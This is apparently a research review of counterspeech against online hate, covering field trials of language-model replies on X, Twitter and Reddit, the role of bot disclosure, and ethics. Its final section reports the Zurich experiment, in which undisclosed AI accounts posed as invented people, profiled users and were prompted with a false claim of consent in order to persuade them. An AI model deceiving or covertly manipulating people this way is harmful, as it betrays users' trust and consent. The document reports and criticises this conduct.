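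A polite tone did not prevent a backlash in a field experiment on political misinformation. In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) replied with corrections to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. According to MIT News, the replies were polite and linked to solid evidence, yet the corrected users then retweeted news that was lower in quality and more partisan, and their retweets contained more toxic language. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that a correction may make people defensive or shift their attention from accuracy to social concerns. In an earlier experiment by the same team, described by the University of Exeter, neutral reminders about accuracy improved what people shared. The backlash may therefore have come more from being contradicted in public than from the subject of accuracy.

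Some counterspeech closely resembles these corrections. If the system answers the comment about the Somali families with employment figures and a link, it also publicly corrects a stranger. The experiment studied false news rather than hate speech, and someone who retweets a toxic message hasn't necessarily become more hateful, but the results are still good reason to check what authors do after a reply, even when they don't answer it.

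### Ordinary threads and hate groups

In trials, researchers choose the messages and usually send one to each author. To learn how other kinds of reply work, they analyse existing conversations, where nobody assigned the replies at random. A calm reply may get a calm answer only because the original post was mild. Comparing similar posts and users reduces this problem, but researchers can match them only on what they can measure.

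Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2025), in *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, analysed 130,127 threads on German Twitter from 2015 to 2018, a period of bitter argument over refugees. Plain opinions without insults, even when given without evidence, preceded the least hate in the other user's next tweet, in the thread and in the whole day's discussion. Sarcasm was also associated with calmer threads. Constructive comments, which gave facts, asked honest questions or pointed out contradictions, were followed by less toxic language in the next tweet, but also by language more like that of organised extreme groups.

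Tweets that mentioned the writer's own group or another group tended to precede more hate, even when the tweet was inclusive. So did tweets expressing fear, disgust and, usually, anger. This is a problem for counterspeech, because a defence of Somalis will often name them. The empathetic replies in the Twitter trials also named the group they defended. Lasser and colleagues found too few appeals to empathy in the German threads to judge that strategy, so their results don't contradict the trials. But they do suggest trying "these families" instead of "Somalis" where the meaning is clear.

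Garland and colleagues (2022) analysed the same collection of threads, and their results suggested that counterspeech may help most when people organise it. But organised counterspeech can also provoke people. Lasser and colleagues describe how so many members of the counterspeech network #iamhere responded to a post that they overwhelmed the conversation, and critics accused the group of bullying. An automated system could overwhelm a conversation in the same way without any volunteers.

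Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied people who posted hate speech in their first comment in one of 104 Reddit forums devoted to hate. They compared 16,513 sets of three similar newcomers, of whom one received counterspeech, one another kind of reply and one no reply. Counterspeech made newcomers 2.0 percentage points less likely to post in another thread of the forum, while a hateful reply made them 3.1 points more likely to do so. The newcomers who left may have changed their minds or moved to a forum where nobody would challenge them.

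Within the original thread, more toxic counterspeech was more likely to draw a toxic answer. Even mild counterspeech drew toxic answers more often than other mild replies did, so politeness reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Counterspeech could therefore make a thread more hostile while making a newcomer less likely to return.

Whether hostility drives newcomers away is less clear. USC Viterbi's *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (2024) describes what seems to be an earlier version of this analysis. In that version, polite counterspeech had little or no effect, while hostile counterspeech made users about 10 per cent more likely to leave. In the later version, toxicity made no significant difference to whether newcomers stayed, and non-toxic counterspeech did make them less likely to return. This change is a reason not to rely heavily on any one observational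 result about tone. Keith Burghardt, one of the researchers, advised against hostile replies even when they seemed to work, because they could start flame wars or drive people to more extreme, unmoderated forums.

### Effects on bystanders and targets

*Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023), a review of 90 papers, recommends choosing the audience before the message. It highlights the "movable middle", people without firm opinions who are willing to listen. A factual reply may inform these readers even if it makes the post's author defensive.

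The trial of perspective messages offers some evidence on how bystanders react. Hateful tweets that received a message got 0.91 likes on average, less than half as many as unanswered tweets. Gennaro and colleagues counted deleted tweets as having no likes, which lowers the average, but three or four extra deletions per hundred can hardly explain so large a drop unless those tweets were unusually popular. The result is tentative (adjusted p = 0.080), but it is evidence against the fear that a reply always spreads the post it condemns, at least on Twitter as it worked in early 2022.

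Siegel and Badaan also surveyed 500 people in Lebanon to see how such messages affect readers. The endorsed appeal to a shared religion made respondents rate sectarian tweets less favourably, while an appeal to shared national identity, without an endorsement, made them rate the tweets more favourably. A well-meant reply can therefore increase bystanders' sympathy for the hateful message, and an operator who monitors only the author would miss this.

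The trials on Twitter and Reddit measured what people posted, not how the targets felt. The interests of author and target can conflict. "I can see why you're angry about housing" may keep the author calm, but a Somali woman targeted by the post may take it as an excuse for the insult. A sharp denunciation may reassure her that someone is on her side but provoke the author into attacking her again.

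### Choosing a tone and a strategy

The safest inference is that the system shouldn't insult or mock the author. The evidence is observational, but toxic replies drew toxic answers in the Reddit forums, and no trial has shown a benefit that would justify the risk. Sarcasm is harder to judge because it was associated with calmer threads in Germany, but a joke that misfires can look like contempt, and a language model may not know the community well enough to tell the difference.

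Asking the author to consider the other person's perspective has the best experimental support. Two randomised trials found that it led authors to delete more posts, though overlapping teams ran both trials on the same platform, and the first trial's adjusted result fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence that it makes authors less hateful afterwards is weak. Polite disapproval may work nearly as well, and it would be easier to automate because it requires less knowledge of the target group.

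Correcting an author with facts calls for more caution than raters' preferences suggest. In the study that labelled the scope and trait of stereotypes, raters preferred replies with specific facts, but they weren't the people being corrected. If many bystanders are reading a false claim, the system could give one well-sourced fact, addressed to readers in general, without demanding that the author admit a mistake. None of these studies tested this compromise directly.

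The choice also depends on the author. People new to a hate group may be more open to a challenge than established members, whom Hickey and colleagues didn't study. An author whose friends all post the same slurs may react badly to a bare reprimand. An operator might then reply only when enough undecided bystanders are present to justify the likely quarrel, although this leaves some targets without a public defence. It also matters who appears to be replying, which Kevin Munger tested in an earlier experiment on Twitter.

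A reasonable first attempt at a reply to the comment about the Somali families would be: "Think of the last time a stranger online decided what you were like. These families are reading this today." It uses the approach that did slightly better in the perspective trial, doesn't order the author to do anything, and avoids repeating the insult. Based on the trial's figures, an operator should expect most authors to ignore such a reply, a few to delete their comment because of it, and a larger number to answer with hostility.

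## What happened when language models replied on a live platform

The best evidence on counterspeech written by language models comes from two field trials on X (formerly Twitter), and neither gives much reason to expect it to calm hateful authors. In the larger trial, replies that a model wrote for each post did no better than fixed messages and may have done worse. In the Polish trial, hateful posts answered by a bot attracted fewer likes per view but more replies. In both trials, people checked the posts and the replies before any reply appeared, so neither tested an unsupervised language model.

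### Fixed and tailored replies on X

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, studied 2,664 users of X who had posted hateful messages in June and July 2024. The researchers searched for posts by keyword, read them to remove any that weren't hateful, and randomly assigned the users to five groups. One group received a fixed message appealing to empathy, and another received a fixed message warning of consequences. For two other groups, Llama 3 70B, a leading open model at the time, tailored a reply to each user's post using one of the same strategies. The fifth group got no reply.

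The researchers used five versions of each fixed message. One warning began "The internet has a long memory" and told the user to consider the personal consequences of posting. For the tailored replies, they instructed the model to work out why the post was harmful, then write 30 to 40 words in a respectful tone. When a user swore at Islam, the model replied that such speech could lead to violence against Muslims and "can also damage your personal and professional reputation". All replies came from accounts that looked like ordinary users with unisex English names, and each user who was sent a message received only one reply.

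Over the next two weeks, the researchers measured whether each author deleted the original post, how many further hateful posts they wrote, and how much the average toxicity of their posts changed from the previous two weeks. Software classified the later posts, up to 100 per author. The averages were as follows.

| Reply | Authors who deleted the post | Later hateful posts per author | Change in toxicity |
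|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Fixed empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Fixed warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Tailored warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Bär and colleagues then adjusted for differences between users, such as how much hate they had posted before. Compared with no reply, the fixed warnings reduced later hateful posts by 1.03 per user (p = 0.022), or about 11 per cent. Tailored empathy made users 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete the post (p = 0.035), and fixed empathy 2.62 points less likely (p = 0.055). No kind of reply had a significant effect on toxicity.

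The researchers also compared tailored replies with fixed ones. Users who received a tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received a fixed warning (p = 0.032). Toxicity rose by 2.80 percentage points more after tailored empathetic replies than after fixed ones (p = 0.048). Deletions didn't differ significantly.

### Whether the tailored replies backfired

The 0.84 extra hateful posts come from a comparison with fixed warnings, so they don't show that tailored warnings backfired by provoking more hateful posts than silence would have. Authors who got a tailored warning wrote about as many hateful posts as those who got no reply (9.16 and 9.07), and slightly fewer after the adjustment. On these figures, the tailored warnings had no effect and the fixed ones helped a little, so an operator who switched from fixed to tailored warnings might lose a small benefit.

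The evidence that tailored empathy backfired is a little stronger, because fewer authors in that group deleted their posts than in the group that got no reply. Perhaps some refused to be seen giving in. But the group's other results conflict, since its toxicity rose most, yet its authors wrote fewer hateful posts than those who got no reply. The toxicity measure is also unstable because it is a percentage change. An author whose average score goes from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as twice as toxic, although both scores are low. The gap between tailored and fixed empathy shrank from 6.75 points to 2.80 once the researchers adjusted for differences between authors. The scores came from Perspective, which has its own biases.

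Chance could also explain all these results. Four kinds of reply and three outcomes make 12 comparisons with the group that got no reply. Even if none of the replies had any effect, 12 independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 46 per cent of the time. A Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0042. The smallest p-value was 0.022, so none of the 12 results is significant after correction, including the apparent benefit of fixed warnings. Nor are any of the six comparisons between tailored and fixed replies, for which the threshold is 0.0083. Bonferroni is strict and can hide real effects, but these results would also fail milder standard corrections.

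A further analysis weakened the case against tailored warnings. When Bär and colleagues allowed the effects to differ for subscribers to X Premium, whose posts the platform promotes, the difference of 0.84 posts was no longer significant (p = 0.107). Subscribers also appeared to react worse than other users to empathy, especially when a model had written it. They may be performing for a larger audience, but the finding is one subgroup result among many tests.

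The trial offers fairly good evidence that these empathetic messages did not lead users to delete more of their posts. The plausible range for the effect of fixed empathy, calculated from the p-value, runs from about 5.3 percentage points fewer deletions to 0.1 more. This is hard to reconcile with the increase that Hangartner and colleagues found in 2021. Bär and colleagues suggest that X had become more hostile since then. The wording may also matter, because their fixed messages made general appeals such as "Let's choose to be kind" and never named the people under attack.

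Warnings may still have small benefits that the trial on X missed. In the trial by Gennaro and colleagues, perspective messages raised deletions by 3.6 percentage points. The trial on X, with about 530 authors in each group, had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size.

### Why tailoring may not have helped

Bär and colleagues suggest that users who received the replies may have realised that a machine was answering them and felt deceived. They cite research in which people recognised tailored messages as machine-written more easily than general ones. Some later summaries present this suggestion as a result of the trial, but the researchers never asked the users who they thought had written the replies.

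The study can't distinguish this explanation from simpler ones, because people wrote all the fixed messages and the model wrote all the tailored replies. The two also differed in content. One fixed warning, "Employers, family members, and friends may see what you post online," appeals to the recipient's own interests without saying what is wrong with the comment. A tailored warning to the person who commented on the Somali families might have said, "Calling Somalis spongers encourages discrimination, and it could damage your reputation." This accuses him before warning him, and he might resent the accusation whoever wrote it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test fixed messages written by a model and tailored replies written by people.

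Some of the tailored replies were also poor. One repeated the antisemitic slur it objected to, a fault that earlier models shared. Another responded to "JOE BIDEN IS A NAZI" by describing how people suffered under the real Nazis. That post insults a politician but doesn't attack a group, and its author probably expected an argument about Biden. The researchers had read both the posts and the replies, so a person's approval doesn't guarantee that a reply is sensible.

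The results also provide little evidence about unequal treatment. The search terms covered religious, ethnic and cultural groups, but included none for women, LGBT people or disabled people, and only one old slur for Black people. Bär and colleagues don't report results by target group or by the poster's dialect. Tailored replies might therefore have worked better for some groups than others without affecting the averages much.

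### A bot answers attacks on refugees in Poland

Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, measured how other users responded to hateful posts, whereas the trial on X tracked the people who wrote them. In August and September 2023, their system searched Twitter four times a day for Polish posts attacking Ukrainian refugees and randomly chose which ones to reply to. GPT-4 wrote the replies, which were limited to 200 characters and could draw on 23 articles that the researchers had checked. The account's profile identified it as a bot, although the researchers instructed GPT-4 to write as a young Polish person. The bot posted 753 replies and left 729 hateful posts unanswered for comparison.

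The main outcome was the number of likes a post gained per view, counting both from shortly after the bot's reply until six days after the bot's last reply in the experiment. Dividing by views matters because posts that more people see usually get more likes. The researchers calculated replies per view in the same way, excluding the bot's own replies. The table shows both measures per 100 views. "Original" posts started a thread, while "comments" were replies to another post.

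| Hateful posts | Likes without bot | Likes with bot | Change | Replies without bot | Replies with bot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at least 10 views | 3.46 | 2.66 | −23% | 0.32 | 0.81 | +158% |
| Original, at least 100 views | 3.65 | 3.37 | −8% | 0.26 | 0.34 | +28% |
| Comments, at least 10 views | 3.31 | 3.62 | +8% | 0.28 | 1.34 | +387% |
| Comments, at least 100 views | 3.79 | 3.19 | −16% | 0.22 | 0.30 | +40% |

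(The percentages are the researchers' own and differ slightly from those the rounded rates would give.)

The 23 per cent fall in likes per view is the main sign that a model's reply can make bystanders less willing to endorse hate. The effect is small in absolute terms, at about 0.6 fewer likes for a post that gained a typical 80 views. The evidence is also weak. Of the four changes in likes, only this one was significant (p = 0.027), and the Bonferroni threshold for four comparisons would be 0.0125. The test also appears to have been one-sided, and a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, to just over 0.05.

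The two groups of posts weren't fully comparable either. Reviewers removed posts from the reply group when GPT-4's draft was bad, but the unanswered posts had no drafts to reject. GPT-4 had particular trouble with posts containing images, videos or links, so more of these probably remained in the unanswered group. If such posts attract more likes per view, the bot's replies would seem more effective than they were.

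### More replies, for unknown reasons

The bot's effect on the number of replies was larger and less likely to be due to chance, at least for posts with 10 or more views. The p-value was 0.0012 for original posts and far lower for comments. But Podolak and colleagues did not classify the content of the extra replies. If a bot answers the comment about the Somali families and one more person joins in, that person might thank the bot, mock it or repeat the attack. Any of these replies would lengthen the thread, but only the first would reassure the families.

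The researchers suggest that people are more willing to comment when someone else already has. At least 39 per cent of the bot's replies to original posts with 10 or more views were the first in the thread, as were at least 48 per cent of its replies to comments. The bot may therefore have started conversations under posts that would otherwise have been ignored. The researchers suspect that many of the extra replies came from the author or people already following the discussion. If so, some of them were probably hostile, but this is a guess.

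The percentages are so large partly because replies were rare to begin with. A post with ten views and one reply has a rate of 10 replies per 100 views, about 30 times the average for unanswered original posts, so a few such posts can raise the average a lot. For posts with at least 100 views, the increases were much smaller and not statistically significant.

Links may have prompted more argument. Of the 753 replies, 398 linked to one of the checked articles. Under original posts, the increase in replies was 24 per cent larger when the bot gave a link, while likes per view did not differ. This fits the finding that polite corrections with links can make people defensive. But the bot may have used links more often under posts about the cost of supporting refugees, and such posts could attract more replies anyway.

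The Polish trial didn't track whether authors deleted their posts or wrote more hateful ones, and the trial on X didn't measure what happened in the threads. So neither trial could show whether a reply that reduced support for a post also made its author angrier.

### What the reviewers stopped

In Podolak and colleagues' study, four reviewers checked the posts and replies, and had 45 minutes to approve or reject each draft reply. They rejected 406 of the 1,282 replies that GPT-4 wrote, for the following reasons.

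| Reason for rejection | Drafts |
|---|---|
| The post wasn't hateful | 238 |
| The reply was on topic but of low quality | 91 |
| The reply was off topic | 43 |
| The reply contained false or unverified claims | 16 |
| The article cited did not support the reply | 15 |
| The reply was controversial | 3 |

Without the reviewers, 19 per cent of the bot's replies would have gone to people who had written nothing hateful, even though the detector's precision in the researchers' own test had been 100 per cent. They had trained it on only 632 posts, and then a dispute broke out over imports of Ukrainian grain. The detector misclassified many complaints about grain as attacks on refugees. A system that monitors a local newspaper's comments could fail in the same way when residents complain about a new council housing policy.

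Even when the post was hateful, the reviewers rejected 168 of the 1,044 draft replies, or 16 per cent, as unsuitable. GPT-4 sometimes tried to refute true statements because they were slightly critical of Ukrainians. In one reply it defended Ukrainians as "our workforce", which implies that their welcome depends on their usefulness. The reviewers caught that reply, but all four were white Polish men aged 20 to 25 with a university-level education. Ukrainian refugees might have objected to other replies that the reviewers found acceptable.

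The published figures don't add up. Subtracting the 406 rejected drafts from 1,282 leaves 876, but the bot posted only 753 replies. The paper's appendix describes the review process in detail but doesn't account for the other 123. Some users may have deleted their posts before the bot could reply. If that happened more in one group than the other, it would be another reason for caution about the comparison.

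Bär and colleagues also checked each reply for tone, bias and cultural sensitivity, but they don't say how many they rejected or changed. The modest results of both trials therefore come from replies that people had already screened. An unsupervised system would make additional mistakes, and neither trial can show how much harm those mistakes would do, because the reviewers prevented them.

GPT-4 cost about five cents per reply, or roughly 60 dollars for all 1,282 drafts, so the reviewers' time would have been the main expense, and an operator might be tempted to drop them. But review took up to 45 minutes, and Podolak and colleagues found that fewer than half of tweets had received 80 per cent of their eventual views within five hours, so waiting for approval probably lost the bot few readers.

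### Why raters preferred tailored replies

Other research seems to contradict the trial on X. In *Contextualized Counterspeech*, Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues (2025) found that people rated tailored replies as more suitable and more persuasive than generic ones. The same group's larger study, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), partly confirmed this. Nearly 4,800 people rated replies that Llama 2 13B had written to toxic comments in political forums on Reddit. About half saw only the comment and the reply, and the rest also saw the surrounding context.

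Raters who didn't see the context gave the best scores to replies from a model that had read the preceding conversation and ten of the author's earlier posts. They rated these replies above generic ones for suitability and likely effect on the author. Among raters who saw the context, replies based on the preceding conversation alone showed the clearest gain in how persuasive they seemed for the author.

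Much of the contradiction comes from differences in terminology. In the Reddit studies, a "generic" reply was one written by a model that had read only the toxic comment. The same kind of reply counted as "contextualized" in the trial on X. The Reddit raters therefore compared replies tailored to the comment with replies that also took account of the conversation or the author, and never judged a fixed message like the warnings on X. A fixed message could work slightly better than a reply based on the post alone, and adding the thread could still improve such a reply.

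The Reddit raters estimated how a reply would affect someone else, whereas the trial on X recorded what authors actually did. A reader may admire a careful explanation of why a comment about Somalis is unfair, even if the comment's author sees it as a lecture from a stranger. The raters also agreed poorly about which replies were better. The top-rated replies were longer than the generic ones, which may have made them seem more thoughtful.

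The 2026 study also casts some doubt on whether machine-like writing explains the disappointing results on X. Raters found replies from the models with extra training more human, but less suitable and less persuasive. In one version trained partly on Reddit comments, 91 per cent of replies contained no recognisable attempt at moderation, such as an appeal to speak respectfully, and 9 per cent were toxic. Raters preferred replies with a clear attempt at moderation, even though these sounded more artificial. A person who has just been rebuked may feel differently, so machine-like writing could still be the explanation.

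An operator shouldn't rely on automatic quality scores to choose between such versions either. The software ranked that version among the best, and its ranking of the seven versions that people rated tended to disagree with theirs.

### Related trials on Reddit

No trial of public counterspeech by the leading models of late 2026 appears to have been published, and reports from that year describe older software. Newer models would probably make fewer of the mistakes that the Polish reviewers caught, but better writing might not change how people react when a stranger corrects their posts. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and saw no qualitative difference between its replies and Llama's.

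The most automated trial did not use a language model to write its replies. *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Reddit from November 2019 to April 2020. When software detected a personal insult, a bot automatically chose and posted one of 35 messages written by the researchers. The researchers compared 2,955 people who received replies with 21,048 who did not. The replies reduced the rate of later insults. Messages of appreciation worked best, and some other strategies did not work.

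This is encouraging for fixed messages, but the task was easier than answering hate speech. The bot replied only when a trained classifier and a grammatical rule both indicated that a comment insulted the person it addressed. The comment about the Somali families wouldn't qualify, because it attacks a group and doesn't contain the word "you". After a manual pilot suggested the bot would be unwelcome in forums about mental health, sports, gaming and men's rights, the researchers kept it out of them, but an operator trying to reduce hate may have to work in such places.

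Longer conversations with a model have not clearly changed behaviour. For *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited people whose comments had been removed for toxicity to talk to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT models. About 12 per cent responded, and 893 took part in the experiment. Some hostility appeared in 21 per cent of conversations and some self-reflection in another 21 per cent, though the proportions depended heavily on the chatbot's approach.

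Over the following month, participants who had talked to a chatbot were not significantly less toxic than those who had agreed to take part but had no conversation. The participants were volunteers and the conversations took place away from the original thread, so they should have been easier to influence than strangers whom a bot rebukes in public. The experiment concerned toxicity in general and can't rule out a small effect. But it shows that a thoughtful answer to a chatbot is poor evidence of better behaviour later, so an operator who judged a system by its most encouraging conversations could easily be misled.

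People are already using automated replies without waiting for better trials. Tech Times' *WannaCry Hero Builds AI Bot to Trap Internet Trolls in Endless Arguments* (2026) describes a bot built by Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who helped stop the WannaCry cyberattack. The bot argues with suspected serial harassers, using a model that Hutchins instructed to be "calm and annoying". It is meant to take up their time so that they have less for people. A long quarrel therefore counts as success, whereas in a newspaper's comment section it might expose the target to more abuse.

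### Choosing between fixed and tailored replies

If a system posts replies automatically, fixed messages are the safer choice at present, because tailoring replies adds known risks and has not yet been shown to improve how authors behave. The trial on X did not prove that fixed messages work better, since its differences could be due to chance. An operator can ask members of the targeted groups to check a fixed message once, before anyone receives it. The message can't include an invented employment figure or repeat a new slur, and its wording doesn't change if the author writes in African American English.

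A fixed message can still reach the wrong person, so the operator should choose wording that does little harm when the detector makes a mistake. One of the empathetic messages on X began "Hate speech like this can cause real harm", which would falsely accuse the Somali tenant who quoted "Send them back" to object to it. A reminder that there are people behind every screen would puzzle her, but it wouldn't call her comment hateful.

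However, a fixed message can't address a specific claim. Bystanders who read a warning about the author's job prospects learn nothing about who gets the new housing, and the warning doesn't defend the Somali families. Regular readers of a local newspaper would also soon recognise the same few sentences and might start to mock them, whereas each author on X received a single message. A tailored reply may be worth the risk when a false claim is spreading among undecided readers, provided someone who knows the subject checks it first.

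## Who appears to be speaking: identity, disclosure and trust

A reply's effect can depend on who seems to have written it. In a 2015 experiment on Twitter, a rebuke to white men who had used a racist slur had a clear effect only when it seemed to come from a white man with hundreds of followers. A program can claim any identity, but a false claim can anger people who discover it, as happened with researchers from the University of Zurich in 2025. X now prohibits uninvited automated replies even from labelled bots, and EU law requires most bots that talk to people to identify themselves.

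### Four possible speakers

An operator who has chosen the reply "These families are reading this today" could have it posted in four ways. The first is through a bot account that is labelled as automated and lists its operator. The second is through an unlabelled account with a name like "J. Miller", which most readers would take for a person. The third is through an invented persona, which involves a specific false claim such as "I'm a Somali nurse and I live in that building." The fourth is through a volunteer who edits the software's draft and posts it under her own name.

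Researchers have used several of these options. The Polish trial used a labelled bot and the trial on X used unlabelled accounts, but the two differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of labelling.

### The race and popularity of the account

*Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (Munger, 2016) reports an experiment with 242 Twitter users who had directed the n-word at someone. Munger chose users who regularly posted offensive language and either appeared to be white men or revealed nothing about themselves. Accounts he controlled told four groups that "there are real people who are hurt" by such harassment, and a fifth group got no reply. The accounts had typically white or Black male names and matching cartoon faces. Some had ten followers or fewer, and others had 500 to 550, which Munger had bought.

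Only the white account with many followers had a significant effect. In the first week, men who received its reply used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than men who got no reply. The difference was 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and was no longer significant after two months. Munger estimates that the 50 men in this group used the slur 186 fewer times in the month after the reply.

The other three groups also used the slur less, but not significantly so. With about 50 men in each group, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects. There is also some uncertainty because Munger counted men who dropped out of the data as having stopped using the slur. In the most successful group, 18 per cent dropped out, compared with 4 per cent of those who heard from the popular Black account. When he assumed instead that they had carried on as before, the estimates were slightly smaller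 but the pattern was similar.

Among the 84 men who showed a real name or photograph, those rebuked by the Black account with few followers increased their use of the slur in the first week by 0.28 times a day relative to men who got no reply. Munger hadn't expected this result, and the comparison involves only about 17 men per group, so it needs to be replicated. If it is real, a reply from an account that appears to belong to the target group could bring that group more abuse.

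### The ethics of a borrowed identity

An operator who looked only at average effects would give every bot a white face and buy it followers. That would deceive everyone in the thread, including the person who posted the slur. It would also exploit the prejudice the bots were meant to reduce, because that person would learn that white men object to the slur but not that he should listen to Black people who object.

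Automated counterspeech that falsely claims to come from a member of the target group can harm that group. If a program posing as a Somali nurse gets a fact wrong, readers may blame Somalis. If someone exposes the program, readers may doubt the next real Somali nurse who writes. The operator would also be speaking for people who had no say in the reply.

To match a persona to each author, the system would have to guess the author's race. X prohibits developers from inferring users' racial or ethnic origin, religion or political beliefs. Even on a platform that allowed this, the system might guess from dialect and would often be wrong.

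Operators can get some of the same benefit honestly by asking people with real standing to speak. A local football coach with 500 genuine followers could post a reply in his own name, with or without help from a drafting tool. Munger's result doesn't guarantee that this would work, but the coach could answer questions about the reply and take responsibility for it.

### Whether readers can spot a machine

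In laboratory tests, older models were easy to recognise. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) compared replies by Reddit users and paid crowdworkers with replies that Llama 2 produced in four ways. A simple classifier separated the human replies from those produced by three of the methods almost perfectly. It scored only 0.86, where 1 is perfect, on the fourth, which used a version of the model trained on existing counterspeech.

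Two research assistants also labelled 600 of the replies as written by a human or a machine. They agreed on 94 to 97 per cent of them, depending on the version of the model. This shows that they noticed similar clues, but not that their labels were correct. The machine's replies were more polite and less specific to the post.

These results probably overstate how often people would recognise a bot in an ordinary thread. The assistants knew that some replies came from a machine and were looking for them, and Llama 2 is far behind current models. Only three of Munger's 242 subjects accused his accounts of being bots, although he sent them all the same stock message. So an operator can't assume that readers will realise they are dealing with a program unless it tells them.

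### How bystanders received a labelled bot

*Echoes of Norms*, published in March 2026, examines how a labelled bot affects people who see hate speech but usually stay silent. The researchers recruited 52 people aged 18 to 27, nearly all of them students, through the Chinese messaging service WeChat. The participants used a simulated version of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Each chose eight of 27 questions and, for each one, read some neutral answers, a real hateful post and a reply from "Civilbot". A tag identified Civilbot as an official agent of the platform. GPT-5 wrote its replies in advance, and the researchers checked them.

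Each reply was either a question or a statement, had a positive or negative tone, and appealed to reason or to feeling. This produced eight strategies, and each participant saw all eight in random order. For example, a positive statement appealing to reason might offer a study that contradicts the post, while a negative one appealing to feeling might call the post racist. Before and after seeing each reply, participants answered questions about their own willingness to respond. They also rated each reply.

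On average, raters gave Civilbot 3.33 out of 5 for credibility and 3.31 for how far they agreed with it, but only 2.84 for the strength of its reasons. The table shows the p-value for the effect of each choice.

| Choice | Quality of reasons | Acceptance of reply | Readiness to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question or statement | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.915 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.104 | 0.576 | 0.198 |
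| Reason or feeling | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.453 |

Appeals to reason were rated higher than appeals to feeling, especially when the tone was friendly. Friendly questions that appealed to feeling were rated lower than most other combinations. None of the three choices significantly changed participants' confidence in answering hate or their willingness to join in, and Civilbot's overall effect on both was small. The researchers write that tone shapes behaviour, but they base this on interviews, not the measurements.

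The interviews revealed several unwanted effects. Some participants felt they no longer needed to respond because the bot had done it for them. Others lost confidence when it did badly, reasoning that they couldn't answer well if a machine that knew more than they did had failed. A few instead wanted to step in because the bot had missed the point. When the original post was mild, a rebuke could look like an attack on someone who had merely given an opinion.

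Participants also objected to some things from a bot that they might have accepted from a person. Several disliked the idea of a machine attacking a human, although participants' own replies tended to be harsher than the ones they wanted from Civilbot. When Civilbot declared solidarity with a group, one participant said, "I don't care who it stands with; it's just typing words." A labelled bot should therefore avoid lines like "I stand with the Somali families". A line like "Think of the last time a stranger online decided what you were like" seems safer, because it makes no claim about the bot's feelings.

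The label may also have helped. Some participants considered a machine more objective than an ordinary user, and one thought that people wouldn't bother to argue with a robot. In the Polish trial, posts answered by the labelled bot attracted more replies, which gives some reason to doubt that last point. However, nobody knows how many of the replies were arguments. Civilbot's credibility may also have come from its official status, which a charity's bot would lack.

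The study can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing, because every participant knew that Civilbot was a bot. To measure the label's effect, researchers would need to show one group the same replies without it. The participants' comments do suggest that the label makes replies less effective, at least emotional ones. An operator who hides the automation to avoid this takes a different risk, which the Zurich experiment illustrates.

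### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Researchers ran an experiment on the forum using AI accounts. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) dates it to between November 2024 and March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

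The researchers compared generic arguments, arguments in the forum's own style and personalised arguments. For the personalised ones, a model first inferred the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. The instructions given to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Some accounts used invented identities, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

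Their unpublished draft reported success rates of 18 per cent for personalised arguments and 17 per cent for generic ones, compared with about 3 per cent for human users. These rates must exclude many comments, because 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is less than 8 per cent. The draft also reported that users hadn't noticed the AI. If the invented identities were part of the personalised approach, as The Decoder thinks likely, the deception and profiling together raised the success rate by about one percentage point.

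The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after collecting the data. In April 2025 the moderators informed the forum, whose rules ban undisclosed AI. In their statement, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), they called the forum "a decidedly human space" and objected to the invented identities, the profiling and the lack of consent. They would have refused permission if asked. They also said that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee.

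The experiment angered other researchers too. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calling it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members could still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they couldn't.

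The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the ethics committee had earlier advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice wasn't binding. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities before future experiments.

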